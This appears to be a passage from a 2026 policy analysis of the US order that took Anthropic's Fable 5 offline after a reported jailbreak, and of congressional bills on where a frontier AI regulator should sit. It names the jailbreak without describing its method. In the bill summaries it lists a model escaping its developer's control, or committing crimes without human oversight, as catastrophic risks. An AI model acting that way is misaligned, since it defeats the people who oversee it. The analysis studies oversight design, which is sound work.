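Anthropic and the government disagree about most of the facts that would explain the order. Anthropic published its account, while the government's comes mainly from unnamed officials and David Sacks, the president's adviser. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reported many of the competing claims.

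| Point in dispute | Government's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| How serious the jailbreak was | It opened the full hacking abilities of the stronger model | It revealed minor flaws that weaker models could also find |
| Whether Anthropic would fix it | Amodei refused | The company never refused, and officials gave it no details at first |
| Whether Amodei was available | The company said he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives responded within 15 minutes |
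| The launch | It was to be the first test of Trump's June order on AI | The government had explicitly approved it |

These accounts fit three explanations of the order. Officials may have feared a real danger, wanted to punish Anthropic, or been influenced by its competitors.

Evidence besides the jailbreak also points to a real security concern. The NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Anthropic had told officials that it was giving Mythos access to about 50 organisations beyond the 111 they had approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported suspicions that a China-linked group had used Mythos, but Anthropic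 said the White House never raised this in their talks about the order. The request to OpenAI two weeks later also suggests that officials were worried about hacking abilities in general.

The jailbreak itself is a weaker justification. Anthropic tested older and less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also produce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but outside cybersecurity experts also told the administration that other leading models had the same weakness. If that weakness justified withdrawing Fable 5, the government should have acted against the other models too.

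The argument that the order was retaliation starts with the dispute over how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's models. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, publicly called Amodei a liar. A federal judge found that label unlawful in August and wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). But an appeals court upheld a parallel designation in September, and neither ruling was about the export order. Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected.

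Officials were angry with Anthropic. "They screwed us," one said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), explaining that some colleagues had wanted to give the company another chance. OpenAI received a request and was able to negotiate, while Anthropic got a 90-minute deadline, partly because Fable 5 was already public and a quiet delay was no longer possible.

There is less evidence that Anthropic's competitors were behind the order. Amazon develops its own models, but as one of Anthropic's largest investors it also stood to lose from the shutdown. Altman sat beside Trump at the G7 summit a few days later. This shows that he had access to the president but not that he asked for the order, and his own company's model was soon on hold as well. Rasser (2026) raises a better objection in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, and it does not depend on Amazon's motives.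 He argues that when a company's unverified claim determines what the government does, the result is regulatory capture. A US official did say the government had run its own tests, but outsiders have not seen the results.

Most likely, officials genuinely feared AI-assisted hacking and already distrusted Anthropic, so they treated a minor jailbreak as proof that the company was reckless.

### A strict decision by a department that promotes AI

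The order worked against Commerce's own programme to sell American AI abroad, because it showed foreign customers that they could lose the best models overnight. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, as saying the order showed that the strategy behind the programme was "no longer relevant to decision makers". Evidently, a department that promotes an industry does not always regulate it leniently.

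The multitask model is consistent with this, because a safety failure would have been unusually visible. Anthropic had publicly warned that models like Mythos were too dangerous to release without safeguards. If a hacker had used Fable 5 to attack a bank, the public would have known that officials had ignored that warning.

The order against Anthropic is still weak evidence that Commerce would confront a company the government favours, because Anthropic was already out of favour. OpenAI's case is a better test, because OpenAI was on good terms with the president and the government got it to delay and change an important product, which it would not have done by choice. But the request came from the White House, so even this case shows little about how Commerce would behave on its own.

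Companies now have good reason to expect the government to act. According to Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, Michael endorsed export controls in October as a way to keep AI companies in line and said that Anthropic had been under them within two hours of refusing to pull back its model. But companies cannot predict which safety problem would lead to such an order. Anthropic had doubled the staff working on Fable 5's safeguards and let the government test them, and it still lost the product three days after launch. A manager at another company might conclude that good relations with officials matter more than good safeguards. Researchers who find a flaw in a partner's model may also hesitate to report it if the result could be a worldwide shutdown.

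A published threshold would help. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a scale for scoring jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easily someone could use them in an attack, and how easily others could find them. The companies would be helping to write the standard for judging their own products, so a regulator would need to check it. But with even an imperfect scale, officials would have had to explain why Amazon's finding was worse than what people could already do with older models.

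A separate regulator would probably have handled the evidence better. With its own testers and legal powers, it could have compared Fable 5 with other models before acting, and ordered Anthropic to fix the flaw without banning foreigners from using the model. If the law required it to give reasons, Anthropic could have challenged them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by law. Rasser also wants a permanent review agency, with emergency powers short of a shutdown.

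A safety-only regulator might not have been more lenient, however. Anthropic concedes that probably no model can be made completely resistant to jailbreaks, and the regulator could have cited this to refuse Fable 5 before launch, keeping it off the market for much longer than three weeks. It might also have been too slow in a real emergency. The NRC's staff took months to deal with the possible cracks at Davis-Besse, while Commerce acted about a day after Jassy's call.

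A separate agency would not have kept the president out of the dispute either, but an agency head with a fixed term could more easily have insisted on seeing the test results before acting.

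## Proposals for where a US frontier AI regulator should sit

The leading bills in Congress would give the Commerce Department permanent powers over frontier AI, six months after it forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Under each, a new regulator in Commerce would run a system for evaluating advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. Rival proposals would put the regulator in another department, make it independent, or leave much of the work to a body outside government.

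### The FRONTIER Act's adviser and decision-maker

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July of that year. The bill would divide regulation between two Commerce Department officials. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules, receive reports of serious incidents and license private evaluators. Only the commerce secretary could order a company to stop developing or using a model.

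The bill would give the under secretary no promotional duties, an improvement on CAISI, which has some. But the secretary, whose department promotes AI exports, would appoint the under secretary, and would have to consult the appointee before stopping a model but would not need the appointee's agreement. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Senate confirms all the department's other under secretaries but would have no vote on this one. A confirmation hearing would at least let senators publicly ask the nominee how to treat a company the department was helping. The arrangement resembles the AEC's after 1961, when the safety staff had their own director but worked for commissioners who also promoted nuclear power.

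The largest developers would have to hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether they had reduced a model's catastrophic risks enough for its expected benefits to outweigh them. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways, such as a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a risk imminent would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours.

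The secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days on preliminary grounds, and for another 90 days after setting out the facts and reasons in writing. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. The company could then go to court. This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If this had been the law in June, the government would have had to give Anthropic reasons that a judge could review.

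These protections all guard against a wrongful order. Critics of dual mandates worry more about a regulator that fails to act, which the bill does less to prevent. Suppose an evaluator warns that a model could help hackers cause $2 billion in damage while Commerce is helping the model's maker win a large contract abroad. If the secretary suspends the model, the company gets written reasons and a hearing, but the summary lists no duty to explain to the public a decision to leave it on sale.

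But the secretary would find it hard to keep the warning secret. Developers would have to publish the evaluators' regular assessments within 30 days, with sensitive passages removed, and state attorneys general who signed up would receive the evaluators' reports. If one of them thought a company had removed too much, the under secretary would settle the dispute. This process would be much more open than CAISI's is now, and the disclosures would not need the secretary's permission.

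The July bill provided little money for any of this. An earlier draft, summarised in *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, would have given much of the under secretary's work to CAISI, under a director appointed by the secretary. That draft authorised $100 million a year for three years, ten times CAISI's current appropriation, and let the centre pay technical experts above the usual government scale. According to the LessWrong post, the July bill dropped both provisions and did not mention CAISI, yet gave the new office only 180 days to write its main rules. An under secretary with few experts would have to accept many of the private evaluators' claims without checking them.

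### States as a second regulator

The July version would also have barred states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers where these concerned catastrophic risk. The summary names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three pending bills would override stronger state laws.

This change affects the separation of promotion from regulation even though it moves nobody out of Commerce. State officials do not work for the president or the commerce secretary, so a state could enforce its own law against a company that federal officials wanted to protect. States also try to attract AI companies, and California has more to lose than most if they leave. But a company would find it harder to win favourable treatment from several governments than from one. Developers may have to follow several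 sets of rules, however, and avoiding that was the sponsors' main reason for wanting a single national standard in July.

Trahan's revised bill, which Obernolte has not formally joined, sets no binding federal safety standards. It therefore leaves more to the private evaluators' judgement than the other two proposals do.

### Licences, inspectors and emergency orders

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. His bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Private evaluators would assess the models, as under the FRONTIER Act.

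Under licensing, a model would stay off the market until someone at the Commerce Department approved it, and that person might have to defend the approval after an accident. Japan's nuclear regulator had this advantage over the FAA. Licensing could therefore make a regulator in a promotional department considerably more credible. But it would also help a secretary who wanted to punish a company, because the department could delay an application for months without formally refusing it.

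The SAFE AI Act would give Commerce the broadest powers. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline in November and draft text on December 2. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. CAISI could require a company to set and follow limits on how fast its models' capabilities grew. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

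These powers would strengthen the testers but leave them just as close to the department's promoters. Since 2025, CAISI's tasks have included opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Unless Congress removed that task, the centre would write strict rules for American companies while opposing such rules in other countries. The evaluators inside companies would see more than today's testers do, but someone would still have to act on what they saw. The NRC's inspector at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, for example, was shown the rust two years before workers found the hole.

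The draft's timetable is also a problem, because the secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately while most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. In the meantime, a political appointee could halt a model without the standards and evaluators that are supposed to inform the decision, which is roughly what happened in June.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays details from a copy that Politico obtained in October. Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with Commerce and report imminent dangers to it within 72 hours. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of harm through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from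 control. The harm would have to be on about the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, whose longer list of dangers includes chemical and nuclear weapons and serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic was the target of the June order, so it has an interest in narrowing the government's powers. A narrow power has one merit in a department with mixed motives, because it leaves the secretary less room to punish a company that is out of favour. But it does not make the secretary act against one the department favours, and it may supply a legal excuse for not acting.

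A proposal from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, could become important when Democrats take control of the Senate in January. Under the framework she published in October, NIST would set safety standards, and government bodies and private groups would test the models. Her staff have left enforcement open, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). NIST is part of the Commerce Department, but under her plan different people could write the standards and run the tests. An aide said that testing for biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, which is mostly in other departments.

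### Moving to another department

That expertise is one reason to move CAISI to the Energy Department or the War Department. The Energy Department's laboratories design nuclear weapons and have large computers and staff with security clearances. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would put a new testing programme in that department. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the most powerful developers would have to submit their models before selling them.

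Neither department is neutral about AI, however. The Energy Department leads the Genesis Mission, the AI programme that NIST has joined. It is also the successor to the part of the AEC that remained after Congress split off nuclear regulation. The War Department buys AI models and has spent much of 2026 fighting Anthropic over how it may use them. If its testers found a fault in an Anthropic model, outsiders could reasonably wonder whether the finding was part of that fight. If they found a fault in a model the armed forces relied on, their colleagues might want to keep it secret.

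The State Department, another suggested home, is not a major developer or buyer of frontier models. It could help negotiate safety agreements with other countries, but it has little experience testing software. Its embassies also help American companies win business abroad, so moving CAISI there would still leave it in a department that promotes exports.

The Department of Homeland Security is less involved in promoting AI than the Commerce Department is. A bill by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would let Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). If Congress also let Commerce stop a model, either department could act on a danger that the other tolerated. But giving both departments this power would conflict with the July FRONTIER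 Act, which made the commerce secretary's orders the only federal way to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Having one route protects companies from contradictory orders, but it also lets one reluctant secretary prevent action.

### A new agency

Other proposals would create a new body. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants an independent regulator. Senator Bernie Sanders goes further with a bill that would set up a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, and would also permanently ban superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Rasser's permanent review agency, proposed in response to the June order, would focus on security and have emergency powers short of a full shutdown.

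These ideas differ in how much control the president would keep. Sanders's department would be led by an ordinary Cabinet secretary, whom the president could dismiss at any time. The secretary would not be responsible for promoting AI exports, so disputes with Commerce would go to the president as disagreements between two departments. But officials in a department devoted to a single technology might come to see its success as their own. Sanders's proposed ban would make this less likely at first, although a later Congress could repeal the ban and keep the department.

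The president and Commerce would have less control over an independent regulator with a fixed-term head, although Trump's dismissal of an NRC commissioner has weakened confidence in fixed terms. To keep the regulator from being too cautious, Congress could use the FRONTIER Act's test, which requires an evaluator to consider a model's benefits as well as its risks.

Congress could put an AI commission inside the Commerce Department, where it would share buildings and some staff but make its own decisions. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates electricity and gas markets, has formally been part of the Energy Department since 1977, but the energy secretary may not direct its decisions. Japan's environment ministry has a similar relationship with the country's nuclear regulator. Obernolte and Trahan's July FRONTIER Act instead expressly gives the commerce secretary final authority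 over emergency orders.

### A standards body paid for by the industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body for AI. It would be separate from the parts of government that promote AI. It could offer salaries closer to what AI companies pay, and a president could not cut its budget or move its staff to the White House.

But it would depend on the companies whose products it judged, which by the nuclear treaty's standard makes it a worse place for a regulator than Commerce. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, quotes her as saying that "No industry gets to police itself". That is slightly too strong, since American stockbrokers pay for the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which can fine them and expel them from the business.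 It works partly because membership is compulsory and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. An AI version would need similar support, which would again raise the question of where to put the government overseer.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy replied to Hassabis that separate bodies should handle safety specifications, infrastructure and evaluation. A specification might state that a model must not give a novice a working plan to attack a power grid. Evaluation means checking whether a model meets the specification, and infrastructure would include the secure computers and shared test sets that evaluators need. If a single industry-funded body did all of this, it could favor its funders by loosening the specification, choosing easy tests or interpreting the results generously, and outsiders would struggle to tell which it had done. A separate evaluator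 could report that a model had failed the specification but would have no power to loosen the specification itself.

This reply concerns a different division from the one between promotion and regulation, so Congress could adopt it wherever the regulator sat. Cantwell's framework already does part of this. Adopting the reply's division would also improve the private evaluators in the FRONTIER Act, who would propose their own methods when applying for a licence. One supporter quoted in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* likes third-party evaluation because it could quickly build expertise outside the executive branch.

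The executive branch may still control how that expertise is used. Trump's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Those auditors might be independent of the companies and still send their findings to officials whose job is to keep America ahead in AI.

### Arguments for Commerce

The most practical argument for Commerce is that it already has testers. CAISI's staff have examined models from most leading developers, and a new agency would have to compete for the same few people. But Congress could transfer CAISI's staff to the new agency, as it transferred the AEC's regulatory staff to the NRC, and this would probably be easier because CAISI is far smaller. CAISI has also lost some of the people who made it worth keeping in place, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety.

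Supporters of Commerce also point to its technical work on standards, cybersecurity and export controls. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* notes that Trump's AI Action Plan puts the department at the centre of these efforts. But the federation argues that no existing federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth to support them fully, and wants Commerce to sponsor a new laboratory. If the government has to build much of the expertise anyway, it could do so outside Commerce.

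Speed is a better argument for using Commerce, which acted within about a day in June, whereas setting up an independent commission could take years. Commerce's advantage is smaller for regulation that relies on evidence, since the SAFE AI Act's main measures would take 18 months even there. Congress could give the department emergency powers now and set a date for transferring them to a new agency. However, the temporary arrangement could become long-lasting, as the AEC's internal reorganisation of 1961 did when it persisted for more than 13 years.

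The industry's trust in its regulator matters most while testing is voluntary. Companies have given CAISI early access to their models partly because they expect it to protect their secrets and help them fix faults. They might hide more from a regulator they saw as hostile. If a law required access, the regulator would need less goodwill, but it would still depend on engineers to explain their systems honestly. The June order has probably already damaged trust in Commerce, and companies may prefer an agency with published rules to a friendly department that can suddenly change its policy.

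A more ambitious argument is that promotion and regulation belong together. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, cites the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 as a precedent. Under that Act, companies could see the terms on which they would be allowed to build, and the same agency could offer help and demand safeguards. Many sponsors of AI bills share the underlying idea. Congresswoman Lori Trahan, in her office's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, promised protection from catastrophic risks without slowing the innovation that keeps the country competitive.

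The 1954 Act is an awkward precedent because of the AEC's later poor record on safety research and disclosure. Power companies in the 1950s also needed persuading to build reactors, whereas the companies subject to the FRONTIER Act's strictest duties hardly need a regulator's encouragement to build AI. Those duties apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A single law can also cover both promotion and rules while assigning them to separate agencies, as Congress did in 1974.

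### The four questions applied to the proposals

None of these arrangements exists yet, so the table shows who could refuse a favoured company rather than whether anyone has.

| Proposal | Who could say no | Who else would learn of a danger | Who could overrule the safety staff | Staff and powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Commerce secretary, by emergency order | State attorneys general, and the public through edited reports | Commerce secretary | Private evaluators, and a new office with no authorised budget |
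| FRONTIER Act, revised | Commerce | Private evaluators, and states with their own laws | Probably the commerce secretary | Private evaluators, no binding federal standards |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce, by withholding approval | Private evaluators | Probably the commerce secretary | Private evaluators and a licensing power |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce secretary | The public, through developers' disclosures | Commerce secretary | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards |
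| Anthropic's draft | Commerce, for a short list of imminent dangers | The public, through developers' disclosures | Probably the commerce secretary | Private evaluators, whom developers may pay |
| CAISI in the Energy, State or War department | Nobody, unless Congress added powers | Anyone the department chose to tell | The new department's secretary | CAISI's small staff, with more expert colleagues at Energy |
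| ControlAI's independent regulator | The regulator | Depends on its right to publish | Courts, if the law protected it from ministers and the president | Staff from CAISI or new recruits |
| Rasser's review agency | The agency, by steps short of a shutdown | Depends on its right to publish | Depends on whom its head answered to | Permanent reviewers and emergency powers |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, if a law or contract made its decisions binding | Depends on what its members agreed to publish | The companies that paid for it, at least informally | Industry money, no legal powers of its own |
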